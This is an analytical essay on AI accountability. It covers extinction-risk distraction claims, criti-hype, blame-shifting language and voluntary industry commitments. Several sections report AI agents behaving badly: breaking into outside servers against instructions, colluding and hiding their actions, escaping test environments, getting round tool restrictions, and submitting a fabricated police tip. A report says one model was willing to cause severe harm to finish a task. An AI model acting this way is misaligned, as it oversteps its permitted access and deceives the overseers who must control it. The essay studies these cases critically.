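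*Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, an internet forum post, collects the usual arguments for ranking extinction risk above present harms: that present harms affect fewer people than extinction would, that a sudden leap in AI's abilities is more urgent than bias, and that laws already cover present harms. The last argument is the weakest, because New York already had a law against discrimination when hospital software was underrating Black patients' needs, and regulators acted only after academics exposed the problem.

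*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) responded to the extinction statement by saying that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. It argued that a "rogue human" using AI could do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much sooner.

Emily Bender says AI companies are misdirecting people. In May 2026 she told the BBC that they were saying "look over here" and ignoring environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

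Ranking one harm above another does not by itself draw attention from the lesser one. A doctor who thinks cancer is worse than a broken arm can still set the arm. Researchers can measure whether people who hear about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

### Experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, measured it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a hypothesis to fit the results. The experiments worked like this:

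1. One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about immediate risks, and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing.

2. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

3. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

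The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
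| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's fear of catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and most estimates show a slight increase. In June, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read.

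The fall of 0.42 points in May is the only result that fits the distraction claim, and it narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual cutoff of 0.05). It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. Given the June figures, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely.

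This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss bias or job losses. But participants rated the risks in the same survey in which they read the headlines, so the experiments can't show the effect of years of such coverage. Ratings also let a participant give both kinds of risk a nine. The February and May experiments did ask people to rank risks, but Hoes and Gilardi's published test of the distraction claim uses the ratings. Their "immediate harms" also include misinformation and job losses, which worry comfortable people too, so someone could remain anxious about losing an office job without ever thinking about Kenyan data workers.

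The bigger gap is between individuals and institutions. A survey participant can worry about one more thing without worrying less about the others, but a foundation has a limited budget and a senator's adviser on AI has limited time. A few donors, officials and committee chairs decide how to use that money and time, and they may respond to extinction talk quite differently from the public.

### Four ways institutions might be distracted

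In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the institutional version of the claim, in which extinction talk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues reject most of it. They have a stake in the debate, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

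They accept that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. They also point out that executives dominated policy in other industries without any talk of extinction, and that tobacco and energy companies usually played down risks.

They argue that companies still respond to present harms that embarrass them. Their example is Google, which took its Gemini image generator offline in 2024 after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. This shows that companies protect their brands, which helps people mainly when their complaints make the news.

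On legislation, Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, but acknowledge some real trade-offs. For example, removing racist material from training data might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a funder may have to choose between the two goals.

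Much of their case is that nobody has shown the effect, which is different from showing that there isn't one. For positive evidence they rely on Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance. In late 2023 Grunewald compared several indicators from before and after that spring's surge of interest in extinction:

- **Policy.** President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Britain's AI safety summit leaned the other way, with three of its four round tables on risk devoted to subjects related to existential risk.
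- **Web searches.** People searched for leading AI ethics researchers and organisations about as often as before, or more often. In a statistical model, more searches about existential risk went with fewer about copyright but more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- **Followers.** Prominent ethics advocates gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
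- **Grants.** The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, an increase from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

Grunewald, who is closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp, considers each of these indicators weak. The statistical model assumes that no hidden factor drives several kinds of search at once, which is unlikely. The whole comparison also covers only a few months, and foundations often take longer to change direction.

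### Money, staff and legislative time since 2023

The evidence from later years is patchy. At research conferences, there is no sign that safety work displaced work on present harms. Ethics papers grew in number and made up a larger share of the total in 2025 than in 2020, even though safety papers grew much faster.

Whether safety research takes funding from ethics work is harder to judge. In AlgorithmWatch's position paper, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. Ford's grants to DAIR are tiny by comparison. But this doesn't show that DAIR lost money, since Open Philanthropy's donors might otherwise have spent theirs on preventing pandemics. To show that it did, a critic would need to find a funder that moved money from ethics to safety, or a donor who turned down an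 ethics group in order to fund safety. Neither Grunewald nor Loi and colleagues offer such a case.

Loi and colleagues give more specific evidence about staff. In 2022 a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI in 2023 and 2024. This gave people worried about extinction access to the Senate that Kenyan labellers didn't have, but it apparently didn't let them take over the agenda. The senators held nine forums on AI, and only one had "doom scenarios" in its title. Others dealt with work, elections, privacy and copyright.

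Kayser-Bril (2026), an AlgorithmWatch article called *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the charge more directly. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril says AI companies instead shift attention to potential threats, and that this tactic worked. Earlier official documents on AI risk, such as an American one from 2016 and a European one from 2021, did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules. Kayser-Bril writes that a few months after that, von der Leyen pushed to weaken the AI Act, the European Union's main law on the technology.

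These events show that officials quickly began talking about extinction, but not that this talk caused the retreat on regulation, because European politicians were also worried about falling behind the United States and China. The AI Act they adopted in 2024 still imposes duties on providers of AI for hiring, a use in which researchers have found discrimination. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have evidence of a plan, and thinks executives probably just noticed that the story was powerful and used it.

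Political change has since drawn more attention away from present harms than extinction talk has been shown to. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the policy that Grunewald and Swoboda and colleagues had both cited as reassurance. Trump is very unlikely to have been distracted by fear of extinction, which he later called a hoax. A month after the order was revoked, Britain's AI institute stopped working on bias. This clearly narrowed the institute's focus, but the government made security the priority, not extinction.

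A committee of Britain's House of Lords warned that exaggerated, apocalyptic fears must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The near-term risks the committee listed were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The article argues that neither talk of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to people in the global South.

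As that objection shows, the distraction claim assumes that attention taken away from extinction would go to marginalised groups, when it might go to hackers and terrorists instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 kinds of AI risk most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power at 23.5% and disinformation at 22.1%. Random choice would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts weren't focused on a single danger, but discrimination still wasn't among their five most common choices.

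Courts are less exposed to this competition for attention because judges have to deal with whatever cases plaintiffs bring. The NAACP won both of its October rulings against xAI's gas turbines during the autumn when the argument about extinction was most intense. Legislatures and regulators choose what to work on, so they are a better place for critics to look for evidence of distraction.

Work on one kind of harm can also help with the other. An essay in TIME argues that independent audits, which have already exposed bias in face recognition, could also catch systems that escape human control. Richards and his co-authors in Noema make a similar argument about addressing present concerns. In these cases the same auditor can look for both problems, provided that the auditor's instructions include both.

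### Criti-hype

Many critics who say that extinction warnings distract from present harms also say that the warnings exaggerate what AI can do and so help to sell it. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make both charges. In 2023 they wrote in Scientific American that the AI labs justified their posturing with pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They devoted a podcast episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), to criticising Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on extinction with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute.

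Talk of extinction could distract from present harms whether or not it exaggerates the danger. A real danger can draw attention away from a smaller one, as when newspapers drop stories about housing to cover a war. It is also possible that an exaggerated danger would make reporters more curious about everything else AI companies do.

The dispute over hype divided the American left in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher who stayed at the company, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the socialist writer Richard Seymour argued that such warnings present the insiders' work as supremely important and worth enormous investment. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger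 were sincere. In his view, insiders treat the danger as the reason to build AI, because they believe worse people will develop it if conscientious people don't.

Seymour is right that companies use this argument, but Coxon and Sanders drew the opposite conclusion from the danger. Coxon quit, and Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced AI research until the United States has a strict safety regime. Such a bill would be an unlikely goal for anyone using the danger to sell AI.

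Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Jacobin, 2026) answered the sceptics a day after Seymour's article. Phillips admits that suspicion is reasonable after the hype over cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and after false alarms such as the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. But a real danger can follow false alarms, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Phillips also points out that many of the people calling for precautions have no stake in AI companies, including Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of a systemic risk to banks. Bailey's warning is not about extinction, but it does suggest that people can think AI is dangerous without wanting to sell it.

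### What AI can do in late 2026

The claim that AI is weak has become much less plausible. Bender and Hanna argued in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that AI is only elaborate autocomplete. By late 2026, the best systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers despite OpenAI's instructions not to use the internet. OpenAI had also meant to keep the agents apart, but they worked together and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their own models had also got out of test environments.

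"Autocomplete" may still describe how a language model produces text, one piece at a time, but it no longer describes the limits of what the model can do. Bender also argues that the term "AI" has been a marketing device since 1955, when John McCarthy and his colleagues needed a single label for a grant proposal that covered varied topics. She says the systems it covers are separate and purpose-built. That is true of chess programs and face recognition, but much less true of a chatbot that translates, writes software and answers medical questions.

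None of this weakens the case for accountability. A gas turbine in Southaven emits the same nitrogen oxides whether the model it powers is capable or not. Grok harmed women because it was good at making realistic pictures of them. OpenAI's agents could break into another company's servers only because they were skilled. Critics who base their case on AI's failures invite the reply that the next model will fix them, and the newest large models have largely fixed the failures on medical questions in Swahili.

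Some sceptics about hype have reached a similar conclusion. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that AI is a series of political projects, and that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems. The essay *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* blames recent dangers on labs that run reckless experiments in pursuit of something impossible, and calls for intervention against them. Someone who shares Coxon's fears could support the same intervention. Garrison Lovely, who takes existential risk seriously, argues in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that managing it will require challenging the industry's concentrated power.

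AI's remaining weaknesses are also dangerous, especially when people overrate it. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo, and the chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had already taken off when officials checked the report and called off the operation. Branko Marcetic describes the incident in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), and complains that a fixation on future superintelligence makes people forget such harms. Yet the extinction debate gave Marcetic an opening to write about present harms. The incident is relevant to both present harms and extinction, because an ordinary chatbot error could have started a war between two nuclear powers.

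## How describing models as agents can shift blame from companies

After the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo, a newspaper could have written that a chatbot nearly started a war, or that an analyst had relied on a chatbot without checking its answer. Both descriptions are accurate, but only the second names somebody who can answer questions. Helen Nissenbaum wrote about this problem in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*, her 1996 article, which identified four barriers to accountability:

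1. **Many hands.** This is the obstacle that Bovens also described in government. Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

2. **Bugs.** People treat errors in software as inevitable, so a bug seems more like bad weather than somebody's mistake.

3. **Blaming the computer.** A bank clerk says that the computer made an error, and the customer stops asking who programmed it or typed in the figures.

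4. **Ownership without liability.** Software companies claim every right of ownership over a program and use the licence to disclaim responsibility for what it does.

Saying that a model "went rogue" is a newer and more plausible version of the bank clerk's excuse that the computer made the mistake. A bank's computer in 1996 followed rules that a programmer had written, and an investigator could find the faulty rule. Developers train a language model on examples, so there may be no faulty rule to find.

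Grammar can make it easier to blame a model instead of the company behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that a verb such as "says" can lead readers to assume an intentional speaker, even in a sentence as ordinary as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France". They think grammar may strengthen the habit of treating machines as human, though they don't think it creates the habit on its own.

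### Experiments on blame

Psychologists have tested whether human-like descriptions change whom people blame, and the results do not all favour companies. For *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator and staged a crash that another car had clearly caused. Some participants had a self-driving car, and others had the same car with a woman's voice and the name Iris. The participants with Iris blamed their car less for the crash.

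Minjoo Joo's *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine* (2024) comes closer to Gebru's concern. In three studies using scenarios based on real incidents, people who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing. There was weaker evidence that they also blamed the company less.

In two other sets of experiments, human-like descriptions worked against the developer or brand behind the system. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan (2020) described an image-making system as a tool to some people and as an agent to others. Calling it an agent reduced the artist's share of responsibility and increased that of the technologist who developed it. In eight studies for *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that customers judged a brand less harshly for an algorithm's error than for an employee's, because they didn't think of an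 algorithm as responsible for anything. But customers judged the brand more harshly when the algorithm had human features.

People can therefore blame a machine more without blaming its maker less. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi's evidence suggests that a company in trouble would do better to describe the failure as a technical error than as an AI's decision. However, none of these experiments tested the word "rogue", and the participants were members of the public judging short scenarios or a simulated crash. A regulator with months to investigate and the power to demand documents might be much harder to influence.

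### Gebru on the Hugging Face incident

In an October 2026 interview with the Chinese news site The Paper, Gebru discussed the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Sina's *专访｜“随机鹦鹉”论文作者、谷歌前AI伦理负责人格布鲁* (2026) carries the text under a headline that warns against letting "runaway models" become an excuse for companies.

According to Gebru, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security flaws, and when tested, the models did what they had been trained to do. She says proper isolation would have prevented them from having that kind of internet access. She thinks the incident shows a lack of basic security practice, and that people should be asking why the testers failed to control the environment. Instead, she said, people were discussing super-powerful models on the loose, which she called a way of evading accountability. She had made a similar argument in Democracy Now!'s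 *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), accusing technology leaders of lobbying to regulate themselves so that nobody could hold them "liable through existing laws".

Gebru is right that the test environment was weak, and OpenAI was responsible for it. Her claim that the models behaved as trained is incomplete, because OpenAI had told them not to use the internet. If training taught them to break into systems without teaching them to obey that instruction, the models were also flawed, and OpenAI was responsible for that too.

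There is little evidence that talk of runaway machines protected OpenAI. California's attorney general sued the company over the incident four months later. Dramatic descriptions may even have helped the lawsuit, since an ordinary security lapse would have attracted much less attention.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

That autumn, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a browsing tool.

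Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its commercial models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. One page was about a real killing, on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which was written as a recollection of "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. The page contained no description of the killer.

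| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 submits the tip |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds it in its test logs |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report |

The police learned about the tip 81 days after it arrived and nine days after Anthropic found it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date Anthropic found the tip, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date the company told the police.

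The harm was small, mostly by luck. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police checked their records and found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. If it had reached a detective, police could have wasted time looking for a witness who didn't exist, or questioned an innocent person who had been on that street. The victim's family might have heard there was a new lead.

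Claude is the grammatical subject of all four items in Anthropic's list. But the same event can be described with Anthropic as the subject: the company sent a model to randomly chosen live websites, gave it instructions that did not prohibit submitting forms, and took ten weeks to notice the result. The instructions did prohibit logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything "destructive". Anthropic disclosed that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", so it did not hide its own role.

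Anthropic notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Details of the Philadelphia case became public because the city's police issued a statement. In the other cases, users of the affected websites have to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the real-world impact was "minimal".

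Measured against the five-step test, this case is unusual because the responsible actor came forward. It is weak at the information step because Anthropic did the testing, kept the logs, searched them and chose what to publish. The city's police could complain about the delay, but they could not check the account against the logs.

### "The chatbot said it" in court

Gebru told The Paper she worries that if a company's chatbot says something dangerous to a child, the company might argue that the chatbot, not the company, said it.

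Air Canada came close to shifting blame onto its chatbot in a dispute over a fare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It wrongly indicated that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused the claim. The airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

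Christopher Rivers, who decided the case against Air Canada in February 2024, took the airline's defence to mean that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called that "a remarkable submission", held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt about C$812 including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts.

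OpenAI has used a different defence in a far more serious case. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They say ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from people who could have helped. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" of the product. It cited terms of use that require parental consent for users under 18, forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm and limit the company's liability. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. By then plaintiffs had filed seven more suits against OpenAI, four of them over suicides.

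This defence is an example of Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability, and hardly involves the third. OpenAI argued that a teenager had broken the rules for using its product, not that ChatGPT was an independent agent. A critic who looks only for claims about rogue machines would miss this argument, which gives the family less basis for holding the company responsible than an admission that the model had malfunctioned.

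Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, argued that chatbot output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this at that stage, writing that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She also let Garcia pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The judge's phrase is close to the idea behind "Stochastic Parrots", and here it helped Garcia's case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused the death.

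A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

### Why developers say what their models did

Developers have good reason to describe what their models do, because they can't fix a fault they won't acknowledge. Anthropic learned this from earlier incidents in which Claude models accessed other organisations' systems during security tests. In July 2026, it attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. In Nissenbaum's terms, this explanation combined the problem of "many hands"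 with a "bug".

In September, after further investigation, Anthropic withdrew part of its earlier account. The models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation, and the company had accepted those statements. It later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its researchers tested this by rerunning the most serious incident from points partway through and changing what the model could see. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change the model's actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

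The researchers also tested several models in a simulation of a faulty test. The model from the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. A weak barrier can't explain that difference, because all three models faced the same one. Anthropic warned that simulated results may not carry over to real systems, but the results still count against the view that these incidents were only bad security.

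However, Anthropic agrees with Gebru about the barrier, and believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Either a working barrier or a more careful model would have prevented them. The company supplied both the barrier and the model, so it is responsible whichever explanation is right.

The order of these explanations is evidence against the claim about intent, at least for Anthropic. A company looking for a scapegoat would have blamed the model first. Anthropic began with the mundane explanation, then gave one that was worse for business, since customers buy its models and have no reason to care about its test environments. Some journalists still preferred the mundane version. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* said the cause "was not a model deciding to break out".

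Disclosure also exposes a company to punishment that silence might have avoided. The Philadelphia police did not know about the false tip until Anthropic told them. The news agency IANS said in Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) that the episodes had prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, and regulators in the United States and Europe were already making inquiries. A company trying only to escape accountability would have deleted the tip from its records and said nothing. But a company can disclose a mistake because it expects somebody else to reveal it, and disclosing it first lets the company choose how to describe it.

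Calling a model a tool can also shift blame. Willison (2024) quotes the AI developer Jeremy Howard, who compares a model to a web browser, a calculator or a word processor and says its creator can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm. Howard wants governments to regulate risky uses, in areas such as health care and criminal justice, instead of the development of models. That would hold a hospital responsible for a chatbot's bad advice even though it had no part in training it. If critics persuaded everyone to stop calling models agents, companies could still shift blame by adopting Howard's argument.

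### *The Conscience Fallacy*

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, rejects both descriptions. The argument borrows from the French sociologist Bruno Latour's treatment of two American slogans, "guns kill people" and "people kill people". Latour thought both were wrong, because a person with a gun can do things that neither the person nor the gun could do alone. Singhal applies this to AI models in four steps:

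1. A model's judgement comes from people. Some wrote its training data, some ranked its answers, some wrote the principles it is supposed to follow, and some set the thresholds that decide which safeguards surround it. Singhal calls the result "a conscience on loan".

2. Training merges most of these contributions into a single set of numbers, so nobody can see them separately. A flaw in any of them can reach every copy of the model at once.

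3. When the model crosses a line, companies and lawmakers describe the failure as the model's own. California's law on frontier AI, for example, counts certain deceptions by a model against its developer as critical safety incidents. The definition does not mention whoever prompted or configured the model.

4. The company then responds by changing the model, with a new safeguard or a stricter threshold. The people whose decisions led to the failure stay out of the record.

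The fallacy in the title is believing that a system is safe because its most visible component has a conscience. Singhal wants incident reports to cover "who decided, not only what the model did". In the Philadelphia case, that would mean recording who chose to run the test on live websites, who wrote the list of prohibited actions and who was supposed to check the logs. A report could give job titles without names. This would be a small burden for Anthropic and would give the police far more information than the word "unintended" does.

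Under a more demanding proposal, developers that keep their training methods secret would have to prove that their models did not cause reported harms. That would help people like the Raines, who can't inspect ChatGPT's training, but it could encourage weak claims that companies would struggle to disprove.

Singhal acknowledges that companies' safety frameworks already assign responsibility within the organisation, but argues that the developer still chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. This complaint is fair, but it has little to do with treating models as agents, because a company that described its model as ordinary software could judge its own work in the same way.

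Tracing responsibility to everyone who shaped a model could also bring back Nissenbaum's first barrier, the problem of many hands. Those hands include the Kenyan workers who labelled violent text for OpenAI and anyone whose writing ended up in the training data. Singhal guards against this by holding people responsible according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene. The company has most of these, while a labeller paid $2 an hour has almost none. Bovens's simpler approach of holding the whole organisation responsible gives much the same result without needing a theory of where a model's judgement comes from.

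Singhal adapts another idea from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the employee monitoring the car later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Singhal thinks that AI models now absorb the blame instead, "in explanation if not in law". A court can't punish a model, so when a company avoids criminal liability, as Uber did, a junior employee may still be prosecuted.

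### Agents with responsible makers

Singhal accepts that a model can act autonomously without being the only author of its actions. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some independence but has no moral responsibility. Singhal's own article is a modest example, since Claude helped write and edit it and Singhal takes full responsibility for the text.

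The law has long held people responsible for things that act on their own, including animals. In many American states, an owner who knows that a dog is dangerous is liable if it bites someone, even after taking care to prevent it. The comparison suits Anthropic's case quite well, because the company says it had already described milder forms of the same reckless behaviour in earlier models. The more precisely a developer describes a model's bad tendencies, the harder it is to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

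Comparing a model to an employee could make it harder for people harmed by the model to get compensation. An employer is usually liable for what employees do at work, but may not be if an employee was pursuing their own purposes, as the word "rogue" suggests. Another person's deliberate act can also break the legal link between a defendant's carelessness and the damage. A company could use either rule to avoid paying if it persuaded a court to treat its model as a person. Anthropic's findings would not support that argument, because it found no sign that its models had any goal beyond the task it had given them.

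## Company promises, disclosures and outside audits

Most of what outsiders know about the models that escaped from their test environments comes from the companies that built them. Such self-reporting can lead to accountability or replace it. To tell which is happening, outsiders need to know whether companies keep promises that are expensive to keep, disclose embarrassing results and let independent people check their claims.

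### Ethics washing

Companies engage in ethics washing when they use principles, promises or advisory boards to look responsible and avoid binding rules. In a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that companies facing new laws were offering ethics instead, and could shop around for principles that demanded little of them. He still thought an ethics framework could be useful if it involved the people affected from an early stage, was subject to independent oversight, required reasons for decisions and set out what happens when it conflicts with the law.

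The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the few ethicists among the 52 experts the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethical guidelines for AI. He worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected to the phrase, and the group published a softer list of "critical concerns" in 2019. Metzinger then wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* that "trustworthy AI" was a marketing story invented by industry, though he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere. Despite the weak guidelines, the European Union banned harmful social scoring by law in 2024.

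The legal scholar Elettra Bietti warned in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that accusations of ethics washing could also do harm. Her examples of washing include Google's outside ethics council, which Google dissolved in 2019, little more than a week after announcing it. But critics who conclude that ethics is just public relations make the same mistake as the companies, because both treat ethics as a means to something else. These critics also lose the ability to explain what is wrong, since even saying that OpenAI should have paid its Kenyan labellers more is an ethical argument.

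Her warning also applies to safety. If people regard every safety test as marketing, a company loses nothing by skipping its tests.

### The promises of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic made eight voluntary commitments to President Biden. Nine more had joined by the following summer. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies on what they had publicly done. The average was 52%, and OpenAI came first with 83%. The companies averaged 17% on protecting their models from theft, and 11 scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep security measures secret, so some may have done more than they disclosed, but promises that outsiders can't check do little for accountability.

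President Trump signed a new accord on 29 September 2026 with six company leaders: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to four voluntary steps. These include adopting "robust internal controls", working with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and external auditors. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also described internal reviews of risk.

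| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7, later 16 | 6 |
| Outside checks | Independent experts help test models before release | An external auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Bias and discrimination | Companies promise research and public reporting | Not among the steps reported |
| Penalties | None | None |

The accord has stronger procedures than the 2023 commitments, because an auditor and a board committee would have to review the same controls repeatedly. But it appears to cover a narrower range of issues. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls are meant to monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" and stop it from hacking, so an auditor could approve all of them without asking how a model treats job applicants.

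Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". The White House announced no means of enforcement. When asked what would happen to bad actors, Trump mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball points out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The Associated Press reported that the companies were already taking, or had already promised, several of the measures.

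Gebru told The Paper that the signing was more like a performance, according to Sina. She said the United States already had ways to hold companies responsible, but Trump had instead given them the privilege of regulating themselves. She had expected this since the first warnings about runaway models, which she saw as preparation for regulatory capture.

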